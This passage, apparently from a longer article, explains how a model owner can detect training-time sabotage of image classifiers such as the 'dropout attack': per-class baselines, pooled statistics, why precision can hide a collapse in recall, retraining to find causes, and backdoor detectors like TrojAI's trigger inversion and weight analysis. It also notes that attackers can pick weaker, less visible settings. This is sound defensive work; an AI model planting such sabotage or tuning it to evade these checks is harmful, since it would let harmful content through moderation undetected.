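An owner without published figures can train a few models on clean software and compare their results on each class with the returned model's. She doesn't have to copy every source of randomness in the provider's run. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, changing only the starting weights, only the data order, or several sources of randomness together produced about the same spread in results between runs, within 20%. But her runs should be as long as the provider's.

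With a handful of runs, the owner can estimate a class's average well but its spread only poorly. Suppose the true standard deviation is 4 points, and the owner wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm across 100 classes. The table shows how far a class would have to fall below its trusted average to raise an alarm, using Student's t-distribution to allow for the small sample.

| Trusted runs | Spread estimated from that class alone | Spread estimated from all 100 classes together |
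|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 100 points | 15 points |
| 5 | 38 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 20 points | 14 points |

If the owner has five trusted runs and estimates each class's variation separately, she would miss even the 34.6-point fall. Pooling the classes solves this if they vary by similar amounts. Rare classes tend to vary more, so she should pool classes of similar size and difficulty. Coakley and Gundersen also warn that three to ten runs give an incomplete picture of unusually bad results, which are the ones she would compare with sabotage.

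If full-size runs cost too much, she can train a smaller model for comparison. Gu and colleagues described owners who use a simpler in-house model to set an accuracy threshold, and she could set one for each class. If the large model beats the small one on 99 classes but is 20 points less precise on apples, the apple class should be investigated. A narrow lead for the small model proves little, because results vary between training runs. Pham and colleagues found that a 56-layer network averaged 0.9 points better than a 38-layer one, but the smaller network's best run beat the larger one's worst by a point.

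Small models aren't necessarily less reliable for comparison. Coakley and Gundersen found no consistent link between a model's size and the spread of its results. But the small model has to train on clean software too.

### Could the data scientist have missed it?

The data scientist in the opening story of *Dropout Attacks* checks precision and recall and still misses the sabotage. Yuan and colleagues later make a narrower claim, which their experiments support, that developers may miss the sabotage if they check only overall accuracy.

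Precision can hide sabotage in a moderation system, where one class is far more common than the others. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 pictures are harmful. An unsabotaged model passes 98% of the harmless pictures and 10% of the harmful ones, which is 9,604 harmless and 20 harmful pictures. Its precision for "harmless", the share of passed pictures that are harmless, is 99.8%. If sabotage makes the model pass 40% of the harmful pictures, precision falls only to 99.2%, although four times as many harmful pictures get through.

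She might well accept 99.2%. But recall for "harmful" would have fallen from 90% to 60%, and she could miss that drop only if she looked at the scores for the harmless class alone or averaged the scores across classes in a way that hid it.

Yuan and colleagues also concede that a complete statistical analysis with perfect test data could detect every attack of this kind. They rightly respond that nobody has such an analysis and that an attacker can choose a weaker, less visible setting. But a weaker setting also does less harm, so good class-level testing limits the damage even when it can't rule out an attack.

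### A bad score doesn't reveal its cause

A model can fail on a class because someone mislabelled that class's training pictures, because there were too few of them, because of a software bug, or by chance. When Pham and colleagues trained LeNet1, a very small network, on MNIST 16 times, one run failed completely on a single digit. The lowest overall accuracy was 87.8%, probably from that run. The sample dropping attack on MNIST left a model with 88.0% accuracy that recognised almost no zeros. An owner could not tell from these scores alone which model had been attacked.

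She can narrow down the cause by training again.

| Cause | Same software, new seed | Clean software, same data |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | The class usually recovers | The class usually recovers |
| Bad or scarce data | The class stays weak | The class stays weak |
| Bug or sabotage in the software | The class usually stays weak | The class recovers |

Retraining several times gives more convincing evidence. If an honest run fails on a class once in 16 tries, three failures in a row would happen by luck about once in 4,096. But if a rogue employee interfered with only one run, the results would look the same as bad luck. Even when the software is clearly at fault, retraining can't distinguish a bug from sabotage. Investigators need evidence from the code or from records of the run to do that.

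### Would a backdoor detector help?

Yuan and colleagues suggest that Meta Neural Trojan Detection might detect the damage, but they didn't test it. This method trains many small models, some clean and some with backdoors, then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their outputs. To recognise dropout sabotage, the classifier would probably also need examples of sabotaged models. An owner who can train that many clean models already has a good baseline for each class, so the detector may add little.

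The largest effort to build such detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's two main approaches. One of them, trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but the sabotage discussed here has no trigger to find. Trigger inversion might still flag a model that is biased towards answering "apple", because small changes to many pictures would make the model label them "apple", though nobody seems to have tested this.

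Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It works best on small models when the owner has other models to compare them with, and much less well on large ones. Reese and colleagues also found that models nobody has tampered with can develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, so finding such a weakness doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

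A check designed for neuron separation might work better. The attack leaves about a tenth of the neurons before the output with almost no gradients, so their weights should still resemble random starting values, or be unusually small if training used weight decay. The owner could switch those neurons off and retest the model. If precision for apples recovered and the other classes barely changed, bad data would be an unlikely explanation. An ordinary bug that always dropped the same neurons would also leave them untrained, but it wouldn't normally make them all favour apples. This check is inferred from how the attack works, and nobody seems to have tried it on an attacked model.
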